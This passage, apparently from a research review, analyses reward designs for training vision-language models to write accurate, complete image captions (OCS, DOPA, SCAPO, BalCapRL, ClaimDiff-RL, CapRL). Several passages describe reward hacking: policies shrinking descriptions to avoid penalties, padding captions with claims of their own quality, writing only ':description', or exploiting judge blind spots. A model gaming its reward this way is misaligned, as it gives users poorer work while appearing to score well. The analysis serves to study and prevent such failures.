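Nguyen and colleagues propose a reward called the Object Consistency Score (OCS). It is the same F1 as in the kitchen caption example, but with a list of the objects in the image in place of the caption. Precision is then $1-\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$, and recall is the answer's coverage of the list. For an answer that names $n$ objects, $k$ of them correct, about an image with $m$ objects,

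$$\mathrm{OCS}=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2k}{n+m}.$$

| Answer names | $1-\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ | Recall | OCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, chairs, cat (A) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kettle, chairs, toaster (B) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Kettle, chairs | 1 | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| No objects (C) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the caption with the complete list of objects as the reference changes the policy's best response from leaving out the cat to mentioning it.

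They trained InstructBLIP on MSCOCO photographs, using the dataset's annotations as the object lists. In their lighter version of PPO, the policy, the value model and the reference model share one frozen copy of InstructBLIP. Training changes only 20 learned vectors placed before the instruction and a small output layer that predicts the reward. They score the caption only at its end, but apply a KL penalty to every token to keep the text close to what the original model would write.

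To test whether coverage matters, they trained the model once with each reward:

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| $1-\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| OCS | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

Based on the combined averages, for every 100 objects in the images, the original model named about 71 and invented another 27. After training with the CHAIR reward, it named 21 and invented 1. With OCS, it named 70 and invented 5. The CHAIR reward therefore gave a slightly better hallucination score than OCS but removed most of the correct content, so someone who looked only at the last column would have picked the wrong model.

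Nguyen and colleagues report reducing hallucination by up to 41% on MSCOCO and 29% on Visual Genome, a collection with more objects per image. These figures are percentage points. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 59.1% to 17.8% on MSCOCO (with a slightly different prompt from the one in the table) and from 72.0% to 43.0% on Visual Genome, which are relative reductions of 70% and 40%. They don't report coverage for Visual Genome, so part of that improvement could come from the model describing less of each image. On MSCOCO, captions shrank from 110 tokens to 81, but recall stayed steady, which suggests that the model mostly dropped invented details.

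The main weakness of this evidence is that InstructBLIP is an old model. More than a quarter of the objects it named were not in the images, which left a lot of room for improvement. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), people checked descriptions by newer models and found an error of any kind in only 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences. Another weakness is that each OCS result comes from a single training run.

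### Lists from an object detector

Most photographs don't come with a list of objects, but a detector can produce one. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the training with lists from two versions of YOLO, a fast object detector, and kept only detections with confidence above 0.7.

| Source of the object list | Objects invented | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8% | 59.1% |
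| YOLOv8 | 7.8% | 25.5% |
| YOLOv11 | 7.8% | 22.3% |
| Human labels | 6.8% | 17.8% |

Detector labels gave most of the benefit of human labels, but YOLO was trained on human labels from MSCOCO, so this was close to the best case for a detector. Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that a more accurate detector reduces hallucination further. But the two detectors differ by less than one point in accuracy, and with one run each, the gap between 25.5% and 22.3% could be chance.

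Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, used the object detector DETR to build preference pairs for DPO. They sampled two answers to each prompt from LLaVA-1.5-7B, listed the objects in the image with DETR, and marked the answer with the lower $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ as the better one. They discarded ties, which left 70,000 pairs.

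On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 35.0% to 14.7%, and coverage fell from 51.7% to 46.6%. Holding the policy closer to the starting model gave a hallucination rate of 18.4% and coverage of 48.7%. Coverage fell much less than the 51 points InstructBLIP lost with the CHAIR reward. One likely reason is that both answers in every pair came from the starting model, so the preferred answer was never a nearly empty description. In reinforcement learning, each update can make the sampled descriptions a little emptier, and the next round rewards the emptiest of those.

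Methods that change how a model writes without retraining it show a similar trade-off. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them. On LLaVA-NeXT, methods with fewer hallucinations tended to have lower coverage, with correlations of 0.73 for CHAIR and 0.70 for AMBER. Two methods reduced CHAIR while keeping recall steady, but none improved both CHAIR and recall. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) had already warned against the common practice of reporting CHAIR without recall.

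### Marking every object as present or absent

A list of 80 object types leaves many correct statements without a reward. If the program recognises the chairs in an image but not the kettle, the policy gains nothing by mentioning the kettle. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Saying Less* that this is one reason policies learn to say less.

Their dataset, Dense Object Presence and Absence (DOPA), has 5,000 MSCOCO photographs and 160 object labels. They chose the labels from objects that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they planned to train, often mentioned in its own descriptions. They also compiled 894 alternative names for these objects. DOPA marks every label as present or absent in every image, for a total of 800,000 decisions. An ordinary list of objects leaves it unclear whether an unlisted object is absent from the image or the annotators just didn't mention it.

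GPT-5.5 grouped the candidate objects into a first set of labels, which the researchers then edited. Qwen3.6-27B judged whether each object was visible, and the researchers wrote detailed rules for labels that were hard for it to judge. For example, "chair" includes bar stools and visible vehicle seats, but not benches or sofas. For each label, the researchers checked 30 random images by hand. If they found an error, they revised the rules and checked another 30 random images, repeating this until they found none.

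This check can pass inaccurate labels. A label with an error rate of 9% would pass a check of 30 images about 6% of the time, and each redraw gives it another chance to pass. The check is weakest for rare objects. DOPA marks 76 of the 160 labels as present in fewer than 100 images, or less than 2% of the images. For such a label, a random sample of 30 images has no marked example more than half the time. The researchers could therefore easily miss that Qwen fails to detect most toasters, and the policy would then lose reward for correctly mentioning one.

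Even so, the extra labels improved training. A typical description by Qwen2.5-VL-7B names 5.1 objects that DOPA can check, compared with 2.7 for the MSCOCO labels. Long and colleagues used the same method to train the model with each set of labels. Coverage on AMBER rose from 64.0% to 66.1% with MSCOCO labels and to 73.2% with DOPA. The hallucination rates were similar, at 4.6% and 4.8%.

### Crediting each part of a sentence

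GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If answers A and B form a group of two and A gets the higher reward, all of A's tokens have an advantage of 1 and all of B's have −1. The update then makes B's correct mentions of the kettle and the chairs less likely, along with its mention of the toaster. Long and colleagues identify this as the second reason policies learn to say less.

Their method, Subsentence-level Credit Assignment for on-Policy Optimization (SCAPO), splits the answer into parts of sentences and scores each part separately. In each part, a program counts the invented objects ($n_{\text{inv}}$), the correct objects that are new to the answer ($n_{\text{new}}$) and the correct objects that the answer has already named ($n_{\text{old}}$). The reward is

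$$r=\begin{cases}-c_{\text{inv}}\,f(n_{\text{inv}}) & \text{if } n_{\text{inv}}>0\\[2pt] -c_{\text{none}} & \text{if the part names no listed object}\\[2pt] c_{\text{new}}\,g(n_{\text{new}})+c_{\text{old}}\,g(n_{\text{old}}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The coefficients $c$ set the size of each reward or penalty, and the functions $f$ and $g$ control how it grows with the number of objects. Long and colleagues give three aims for the rule:

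- A correct object can't make up for an invented one in the same part.
- Parts without errors earn a reward for new information.
- Parts that name no listed object lose a little, which discourages vague filler.

In the experiments, $c_{\text{inv}}$ and $c_{\text{new}}$ are 1, $c_{\text{none}}$ is 0.1, $c_{\text{old}}$ is 0, and both functions are capped at 1. A part therefore gets −1 if it names any invented object, −0.1 if it names no listed object, 1 if it names at least one new correct object, and 0 if it only repeats earlier ones. If answer B names each object in a separate part, the parts about the kettle and the chairs get 1 and the part about the toaster gets −1. Each part's score is the advantage of every token in it, without comparison with other rollouts.

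The cap also means that a second correct object in the same part earns nothing, while an invented one lowers the part's reward from 1 to −1, so the policy gets the most reward by spreading objects over several parts. For a part that names a single new object with chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $2p-1$. This is positive when $p$ is above 50%, and better than the −0.1 for filler when $p$ is above 45%.

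### What the combined score hides

Long and colleagues compare methods with one score that combines faithfulness and coverage. It is the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of named objects that are correct, which is OCS computed over a whole test set. All the methods below start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GRPO, DAPO and SCAPO train on the DOPA labels.

| Training | AMBER | MSCOCO, original labels | MSCOCO, DOPA labels |
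|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

Models trained with GRPO and DAPO scored below the original model even with the denser labels. This may be because they included fewer facts in their descriptions. In a separate count, the original model's detailed descriptions contained 41.6 facts on average, compared with 31.7 after GRPO and 24.3 after DAPO.

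SCAPO has the highest score, but mostly because its descriptions cover more:

| Test labels | Objects invented, before | After SCAPO | Coverage, before | After SCAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 4.9% | 4.8% | 64.0% | 73.2% |
| MSCOCO | 15.1% | 13.4% | 64.3% | 73.7% |
| DOPA | 11.8% | 9.4% | 50.5% | 69.6% |

On AMBER, the hallucination rate barely changed. If it had stayed at exactly 4.9%, the combined score would still have risen to 82.7. Because the trained model also names more objects, it invents slightly more of them in total, about 3.7 for every 100 objects in the images, compared with 3.3 before. On this test, SCAPO makes descriptions much fuller at about the same error rate but does little to reduce the number of false statements per description. The reduction in hallucination is clearer on the DOPA labels, but the same procedure produced those labels for both training and testing.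 On MMHal-Bench, which has its own questions and a judge, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 39.6% to 33.3%, a drop of about six of the 96 questions.

SCAPO also raised accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions from 83.9% to 87.4%, but the trained model first described the image and then answered with that description in the prompt. The untrained model reached 86.9% the same way, so the training added only half a point. On a newer model, Qwen3-VL, the combined AMBER score rose by 2.8 points, compared with 6.3 on Qwen2.5-VL. This may be partly because DOPA's vocabulary came from the older model's descriptions.

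Long and colleagues also tried scoring whole answers. Penalizing only the hallucination rate cut it to 4% but made coverage fall sharply, as it had for InstructBLIP. With the combined score as the reward, coverage rose, but the hallucination rate rose to 17%. This result seems to conflict with the success of OCS, which has nearly the same formula as the combined score.

One possible explanation comes from the formula. Naming another object with chance $p$ of being right raises the expected OCS when $p>k/(n+m)$, which is half the current score. At a score of 0.8, the threshold is 40%, so the policy gains from some guesses that are more likely wrong than right. InstructBLIP made so many bad guesses that it could raise its score by dropping the worst ones. Qwen2.5-VL had fewer to drop and may have gained more by adding new guesses. The amount of training could also matter, since Nguyen and colleagues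 adjusted only a few vectors in front of a frozen model, while Long and colleagues updated the whole language model. Neither paper tests these explanations.

### Errors outside the list

The description "five red chairs, with a cat asleep on the kettle" gets a perfect OCS for the kitchen photograph even if the kitchen has two white chairs and the cat is on the floor. An object list contains no colours, counts or positions, so the program can't check them. It also can't check whether a description quotes a sign correctly.

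Such errors are common. Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025), in *ZINA*, had annotators mark and classify the errors in descriptions by several models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that SCAPO starts from, the errors were distributed as follows:

| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Attribute, such as a wrong colour | 33.8% |
| Object | 27.3% |
| Text in the image | 15.0% |
| Relation, such as left for right | 11.4% |
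| Number | 9.8% |
| Named person or place | 2.8% |

Even a perfect list of objects would therefore catch only about a quarter of this model's errors. Saito and colleagues also found that errors about attributes were the most common type for many of the newer models they tested.

SCAPO's rule may even discourage correct details of this kind. If part of a sentence only describes the walls as pale green, and "wall" isn't among the 160 labels, that part gets −0.1 whether or not the colour is right. An object outside the vocabulary also gets −0.1 whether it is real or invented, while an invented object on the list gets −1. A policy can therefore reduce its penalties by guessing about unlisted objects instead of listed ones.

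Matching words without their context causes further mistakes. In an example from *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a caption quotes the words "cat in the house" from a shirt, and CHAIR counts this as naming a cat. CHAIR also doesn't distinguish the colour orange from the fruit, so the researchers left the word out of their analysis. If the image shows one person and the caption describes two, CHAIR finds no error, because "person" is on the list.

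Nguyen and colleagues suggest extending OCS to pairs such as (chair, white) and triples such as (cat, under, table), if programs can extract them reliably. Marking every possible pair and triple as present or absent, as DOPA does for objects, would take far more work. With 160 objects, the relation "under" alone would require labels for 25,440 ordered pairs of different objects in each image.

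## Does comparing answers claim by claim with a reference work better?

A language model can split the description "five red chairs, with a cat asleep on the kettle" into claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. This description makes seven claims: there are chairs, there are five of them, they are red, there is a cat, it is asleep, there is a kettle, and the cat is on the kettle. If the photograph shows two white chairs, a kettle, and a cat asleep on the floor, three of the seven are false. A reward computed from claims can therefore penalise wrong colours, counts and positions, which a reward based on an object list cannot, and nobody has to label every possible combination in advance.

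In the usual procedure, a language model first splits the answer and the reference into claims. A judge then checks each of the answer's claims, usually by looking at the image, and precision is the share that are true. A language model also counts how many of the reference's claims the answer covers, and recall is that share. If the answer mentions a cat that the reference caption leaves out, this no longer counts as an error, because the judge can see the cat in the image.

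Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, built a measure called DCScore on this procedure. It also gives credit for true claims that the reference lacks. Suppose an answer makes $N$ claims, of which $T$ are true. Of the answer's claims, $Q$ match the reference, and $E$ are true but missing from it. If the reference contains $M$ claims, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{T}{N}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{Q+E}{M+E}.$$

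The score combines the two into F1. With a reference caption that mentions only the kettle and the chairs, and counting one claim per object, the kitchen answers score as follows:

| Answer names | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, chairs, cat (A) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kettle, chairs, toaster (B) | 2/3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Kettle, chairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kettle, cat | 1 | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| Kettle | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |

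Answer A now beats answer B, but it scores no higher than an answer that leaves out the cat. Mentioning the cat raises the score only if the answer has missed something in the reference, as the last two rows show. The reward therefore doesn't penalize extra detail, but it doesn't encourage a policy to add any once its answer covers the reference.

DCScore matches human ratings much more closely than older measures do. On 500 captions that annotators had rated, its correlation with the ratings was 0.66, compared with 0.42 for the next best measure and 0.05 for CIDEr.

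### Three variants

FeedQuill, the training method in the same paper, checks claims without a reference. Several open vision-language models judge whether each claim in a sampled answer is true. Ye and colleagues then build two sets of preference pairs. In one set, the preferred answer is the one with the larger share of true claims, and in the other, it is the one with more claims, true or not. They train a reward model on each set and use PPO to maximise the sum of the two rewards.

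For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised the DCScore from 24.5 to 34.5 and reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 47.8% to 5.1%. The model can't have reduced invented objects just by saying less, because DCScore includes coverage and went up. The reward for true claims alone raised the DCScore only to 25.2, and the reward for the number of claims alone lowered it to 10.0.

Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026), in *A Glance Is All You Need*, got almost no benefit from a similar reward. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with it, F1 on a set of detailed descriptions went from 0.6815 to 0.6823. Their method differed from FeedQuill's in that they used the judge's F1 directly as a reward and added two other terms, including CIDEr. Their coverage scores hardly differed between any of the methods they tried, so the measure may be too coarse to detect a change. But precision also rose by less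 than a point, even though the captions shrank from 348 words to 164.

*SC-Captioner* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) rewards a policy for correcting its own captions. After the policy writes and revises a caption, a parser breaks both versions and the reference into objects, attributes and relations. The policy gains reward for adding items that are in the reference and for removing items that are not, and it loses reward for the opposite changes to objects and attributes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can penalize a true addition that the reference lacks, but they consider this uncommon with their references, which people had corrected and extended to cover at least 80% of the objects in each image.

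The method mainly improved coverage. Object recall rose from 56.8% for the original Qwen2-VL-7B to 66.0% for its revised captions after supervised fine-tuning and this reward, while object precision fell from 83.7% to 80.2%. Without the penalty for wrong changes, precision was 77.5%.

*RubiCap* (2026) turns the comparison into a checklist. A committee of strong models writes criteria for each image, and a small text-only model scores captions against them. This model can't see the image, so it doesn't penalize the policy for mentioning a toaster that isn't there unless one of the criteria covers it.

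### Rewarding precision, coverage and language together

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, a paper from Apple, argue that each of these methods improves one aspect of a caption at the expense of others. They compute three rewards for every rollout:

- Precision is the share of the answer's claims that are true and "pointable", which means that a person could point to the thing in the image. "The chairs are white" passes this test, but "the kitchen feels welcoming" doesn't.
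- Recall is the share of the reference's claims that the answer covers.
- The language reward is the average of a judge's ratings for clarity, fluency and coherence.

GPT-4o-mini splits the captions and does the grading. GPT-5-mini wrote the references, for about 90,000 images.

The pointing test stops a policy from raising its precision by adding remarks about mood and composition, which are hard to call false. Without the test, the trained model described three stone blocks mostly in terms of harmony, balance and the beauty of nature.

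To discourage very short or very long captions, the language reward is zero unless the answer is between half and twice as long as the reference. Within that range, length has no direct effect on the reward.

### Normalising each reward separately

Ordinary GRPO would add the three rewards and compare the totals within a group. Ye, Saveris and colleagues adapt an earlier method, GDPO, which normalises each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards:

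$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{i,k}-\mathrm{mean}_k}{\mathrm{std}_k}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is reward $k$ for answer $i$, $w_k$ is its weight, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the values of reward $k$ in the group. The program then normalises these advantages again over the whole training batch.

The difference is easiest to see with two rewards of equal weight and a group of three answers. The last two columns leave out the final step over the batch.

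| Answer | Precision | Recall | Sum | Advantage, rewards summed first | Advantage, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | −0.71 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.71 | −1.17 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.41 | 0.68 |

Answers 1 and 2 have the same total, so summing first gives them the same advantage, and training doesn't distinguish the more accurate answer from the more complete one. Ye, Saveris and colleagues prove that this holds for any two answers with equal totals.

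In practice, summing the rewards first is a problem because the one that varies most within a group dominates the total. Recall varies much more than precision in this group, so the totals mostly follow recall. Normalising the rewards separately gives both the same influence before the weights apply. The proof doesn't show that summing first is a mistake, because a developer who cares only about the total would want a tie.

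But dividing by each reward's standard deviation can also magnify noise, as it does in ordinary GRPO. If each answer makes ten claims, a single mistake by the judge could have produced answer 1's entire lead in precision.

### What BalCapRL improved

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B come from three benchmarks. DCScore measures correctness and coverage. CaptionQA tests how well a text-only model can answer questions about an image from its caption. CapArena has a judge compare captions in pairs. The comparison includes CapRL, which also bases its reward on question answering.

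| Model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| RubiCap | 43.0 | 71.1 | −29.5 | 149 |
| CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| BalCapRL | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |

BalCapRL gained 7.5 points on DCScore, 5.0 on CaptionQA and 30.2 on CapArena. It was the only one of the three methods to improve clearly on all three measures. The 7B model also improved on all of them, by 7.4, 4.2 and 14.8 points.

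None of these benchmarks reports the share of false claims separately, so the gains don't show how much hallucination fell. Some errors remain after training. One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a carved pumpkin with a single triangular eye and a wide open mouth. The trained 3B model describes a small round eye and a triangular nose made of a yellow material, and doesn't mention the mouth. The untrained model described the same eye and nose.

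To find out which parts matter, Ye, Saveris and colleagues removed them one at a time from a version with equal weights:

| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Rewards summed before normalising | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| No precision reward | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| No recall reward | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
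| No language reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| No pointing test | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |

When the rewards were summed before normalisation, the model scored worse on all three benchmarks than it had before training, so normalising them separately was essential here. Without the language reward, the model wrote captions almost twice as long, which scored slightly better for content but much worse in the paired comparisons.

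The recall reward, which measures how much of the reference the answer covers, contributed surprisingly little. Removing it changed DCScore and CaptionQA by 0.2 points or less. The CapArena score dropped, but this may be noise, since the paper lists the complete version's score as −12.0 in one table and −19.0 in another. Most of the improvement therefore came from checking claims and judging the language. The run without the recall reward still used the reference, because the judge could consult it when checking claims and the length rule depended on it.

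The length rule mattered much more. Without it, captions shrank to a length of 81 and DCScore fell to 39.0, even with the recall reward. An upper limit alone didn't prevent this, but requiring at least half the reference's length did. Raising the upper limit from twice to four times the reference's length increased DCScore from 52.0 to 55.4 but lowered CapArena from −19.0 to −54.0.

### Using the reference to find disagreements

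*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) gives the reference a smaller role. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, receives the image, the policy's answer and a reference caption. It lists the differences between the answer and the caption and checks each one against the image. It can judge either text correct, both or neither. It also labels each error by type and severity. Minor errors of style have a weight of 1, omissions 1.25 and false claims 1.6.

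Let $D$ be the number of differences, $W$ the largest weight, and $E_A$ and $E_B$ the summed weights of the errors in the answer and the reference. The paper tests two rewards:

$$R_{\text{relative}}=\frac12-\frac12\,\mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\frac{E_A-E_B}{W D},-1,1\right)\qquad R_{\text{answer-only}}=1-\frac{E_A}{W D}$$

The clamp keeps the fraction between −1 and 1. The relative reward is above one half when the answer's errors are less serious than the reference's. The answer-only reward does not depend on the reference's errors.

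Suppose the policy writes "a gloomy kitchen with an electric kettle, two chairs, a cat and a toaster", and the reference is "a kitchen with a kettle and two chairs". The kitchen is in fact brightly lit, and the kettle is electric. The judge might list four differences:

| Difference | Error in the answer | Error in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| The answer mentions a toaster | 1.6 (false claim) | 0 |
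| The answer calls the kitchen gloomy | 1 (style) | 0 |
| The answer mentions the cat | 0 | 1.25 (omission) |
| The answer says that the kettle is electric | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.6 | 1.25 |

With $WD=1.6\times4=6.4$, the relative reward is $0.5-0.5\times1.35/6.4=0.39$, and the answer-only reward is $1-2.6/6.4=0.59$.

Both rewards encourage the policy to mention the cat. If the policy had left it out, neither text would have mentioned the cat, and the judge would have found only three differences. The relative reward would then have been 0.23 and the answer-only reward 0.46. Mentioning the cat raises the relative reward partly because the reference is penalized for omitting it. It raises the answer-only reward because the same errors are spread over more differences. Any other true detail that the judge lists would have the same effect, so a policy could also raise the answer-only reward by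 adding trivia.

Two more rules discourage the model from avoiding errors by being vague or hedging. If the judge finds no differences, the answer gets a neutral reward, so a vague caption can't get a perfect one. A program also counts phrases such as "possibly" and "might be", allows one per 90 words, and multiplies the reward by about 0.9 for each extra one. When the researchers removed this penalty, such phrases rose from 0.89% to 1.75% of the words.

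### Claim scores and overall scores

The most useful experiment in *ClaimDiff-RL* compares these rewards with a simpler one, in which the same judge gives the whole caption a score from 0 to 10. All the models started from a version of Qwen3-VL-32B fine-tuned on captions written by Gemini, and were then trained with GRPO on the same 10,000 images.

The overall scores reduced hallucination quickly, but the policy achieved this partly by writing shorter captions that left out more. The effect was strongest when the judge had no reference. On Capability, a public captioning benchmark, the models had these F1 scores:

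| Reward | Average | Number of objects | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 69.5 | 44.1 | 57.9 |
| Overall score with a reference | 67.9 | 37.0 | 57.2 |
| Overall score without a reference | 65.8 | 31.1 | 55.6 |
| Answer-only claim reward | 69.3 | 45.6 | 59.0 |
| Relative claim reward | 71.5 | 49.8 | 64.2 |

The relative reward clearly improved counts and positions, while the overall scores made counting much worse. A judge that gives a whole paragraph one score may barely penalize a caption that says "some chairs", since it contains no false count.

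Part of this gap may come from the instructions, though. The prompt for the overall score specifies that the judge should penalise hallucination more than omission, but not by how much. The claim rewards fix the ratio at 1.6 to 1.25. Training with a judge that barely penalised omissions would produce the same short captions, and the comparison doesn't test a different instruction.

With claim rewards, a developer can set that ratio directly. The next table compares three sets of weights for the relative reward, before the researchers added the penalty for hedging. The counts are averages per caption on 160 images with descriptions written by people.

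| Weights (style, omission, false claim) | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Heavier weights on serious errors reduced hallucination but also reduced coverage. From the first row to the last, hallucinations fell by 0.86 per caption and omissions rose by 0.43. The best row depends on the use. Someone relying on a caption for a medical image might prefer the last, while a search engine for photographs might do better with the first.

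The researchers stopped every run after 200 steps because the models got worse with further training, as one would expect if the policies had started to exploit the judge.

Supervised fine-tuning on Gemini's captions also lowered the average score on five visual question-answering benchmarks from 66.9 to 58.2, and training with the relative reward then raised it only to 63.5. Applying the answer-only reward to the original model, without this fine-tuning, raised the average slightly, to 67.5.

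### References written by machines

In both BalCapRL and ClaimDiff-RL, a model wrote the references used in training, so the "ground truth" is only as good as GPT-5-mini or Gemini 3 Pro. This may matter less for ranking captions than it seems. When Ye and colleagues recomputed DCScore with references from different sources, its correlation with human ratings depended more on how detailed the references were than on whether a person had written them. The correlation was 0.66 with detailed human references, 0.65 with GPT-4o references and 0.55 with short MSCOCO-style captions.

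A weak reference can still do harm in training. When Ye, Saveris and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini's reference captions with older ones by GPT-4V, DCScore fell from 52.0 to 46.8, below the 51.8 they got with no recall reward. Switching captions also changed the length limits and the text the judge could consult, so recall may not explain the whole drop.

*ClaimDiff-RL* never treats the reference as the truth, since its judge checks every difference between the reference and the answer against the image. This can catch errors only where the two texts disagree. If both mention a toaster that isn't there, the judge has nothing to check. Such shared errors are likely here, because the policy was first trained to imitate captions from the same model that wrote the references. The judge also misses details that both texts leave out, and the paper lists this among its limitations.

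Even so, a reference seems to help a judge find errors. The researchers had Gemini evaluate the same captions with and without the human descriptions. Without them, Gemini found 0.97 hallucinations per caption instead of 1.52, and 0.44 omissions instead of 0.80. It found at least one hallucination in 77 of the 160 captions, down from 111. Since the captions were the same, Gemini most likely overlooked errors when it had no reference. The two evaluations used different prompts, though, which could account for some of the gap.

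### How far to trust the judge

In this work, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the fine-tuning captions and the references, supplied the reward, and later counted the hallucinations and omissions in the evaluation. A policy that had learned to exploit Gemini's systematic errors would therefore score better in the evaluation too.

*ClaimDiff-RL* checks this in two ways. First, three experts reviewed about 300 of Gemini's labels and found 87% of them correct. This doesn't measure how many errors Gemini missed, because the experts reviewed only labels it had produced. Second, GPT-5.2 evaluated the same captions. The rank correlation between the two models' counts was 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for omissions, where 1 would mean they ranked the captions identically. *ClaimDiff-RL* concludes that the judgments are reliable enough for averages over many captions, but not for individual claims, and that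 they don't replace human evaluation.

This agreement was lower for the models trained with the claim rewards. For hallucinations, the correlation was 0.65 on captions from the fine-tuned model, but 0.45 after training with the relative reward and 0.46 with the answer-only reward. According to the paper, the errors that remain after training are subtler and so harder to judge. But the drop would also occur if training had removed the errors Gemini detects and left those it misses, some of which GPT-5.2 would still catch. People could count the errors before and after training to help distinguish between these explanations.

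BalCapRL is less exposed to this problem because one model graded its captions in training and another computed its benchmark scores. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the much stronger GPT-5.4 as the training judge left the 3B model's DCScore at 50.8 but raised the 7B model's CapArena score from 28.5 to 41.7. However, all the judges tested came from OpenAI and may share some weaknesses.

Jain and colleagues raise a more general objection, that judges accept too many invalid outputs. They cite research in which language models accepted about 96% of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. A caption judge with the same error rates would accept about 96% of true claims and more than 75% of false ones. Replacing a true claim with a false one would then lower the expected number of accepted claims by less than 0.21, compared with 1 for a perfect judge. In a caption with 20 claims, one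 invented object would reduce the expected precision reward by about one percentage point, which the judge's random errors could easily hide.

The 87% in the audit of Gemini doesn't account for missed errors, so it can't show whether this applies to the newest judges. Jain and colleagues avoid the problem in training by rewarding a match between the model's internal representation and a numerical summary of the image. This raised precision from 78.8% to 84.9% with captions a third as long, but they also used a judge to measure precision.

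## Can describing an image be turned into a task with a checkable answer?

A judge that grades descriptions misses some errors, and a policy can learn to make those errors. Some researchers therefore set a task instead of grading the description directly. The task depends on describing or checking the image accurately, but it ends in a short answer that a program can compare with an answer key. In one task, a second model answers questions about the image after reading only the policy's description. In another, the policy has to find a mistake planted in a human-written description.

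### Answering questions from the caption

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, introduced the question-answering reward. The policy writes a caption without seeing the questions. A small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, then reads the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the image. The caption's reward is the share of answers that are right:

$$R(c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\mathcal{M}(c,q_k)=a_k\}$$

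Here $c$ is the caption, $\mathcal{M}$ the text-only model, $q_k$ a question drawn at random from those for the image, and $a_k$ its correct answer. The program shuffles the options each time, because the text-only model tends to pick options in certain positions. Drawing four questions instead of one, with repeats allowed, raised the average score on five benchmarks from 47.3 to 48.4.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote five questions for each photograph, chart or document. Qwen2.5-VL-3B then answered every question four times with the image and four times without it. Xing and colleagues kept the questions that the smaller model usually got right with the image and usually got wrong without it, which left about 75,000 images. This filter removes questions such as "What colour is the banana?", which a model can guess without the image, so the caption makes no difference. Training on 20,000 examples that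 had failed the filter gave an average score 1.1 points lower than training on 20,000 that had passed.

The filter also removes questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model Xing and colleagues later trained, can't answer from the image. The remaining questions mostly concern details the model can already detect. Training can teach it to report those details, but probably does less to help it detect the ones it misses.

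Xing and colleagues compared captions by having a text-only model answer questions from eleven existing benchmarks using only the captions. These benchmarks include InfoVQA, which consists of infographics, and MMStar, which covers many kinds of image.

| Model that wrote the captions | Average | InfoVQA | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, no training | 39.9 | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| The same, trained with UnifiedReward as judge | 38.4 | 33.6 | 45.4 |
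| The same, trained with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5 | 49.3 | 47.7 |
| The same, trained with CapRL | 48.3 | 64.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, no training | 48.3 | 60.8 | 55.0 |

CapRL raised a 3B model's performance to the level of a 72B model. Using either of two judge models to supply the reward instead led to reward hacking. UnifiedReward gave higher scores to short captions, and the policy ended up writing only ":description". Qwen gave higher scores to long ones, and the policy padded its captions with claims that they were high quality. But both judges were 3B models, so these results don't show how CapRL would compare with a strong judge.

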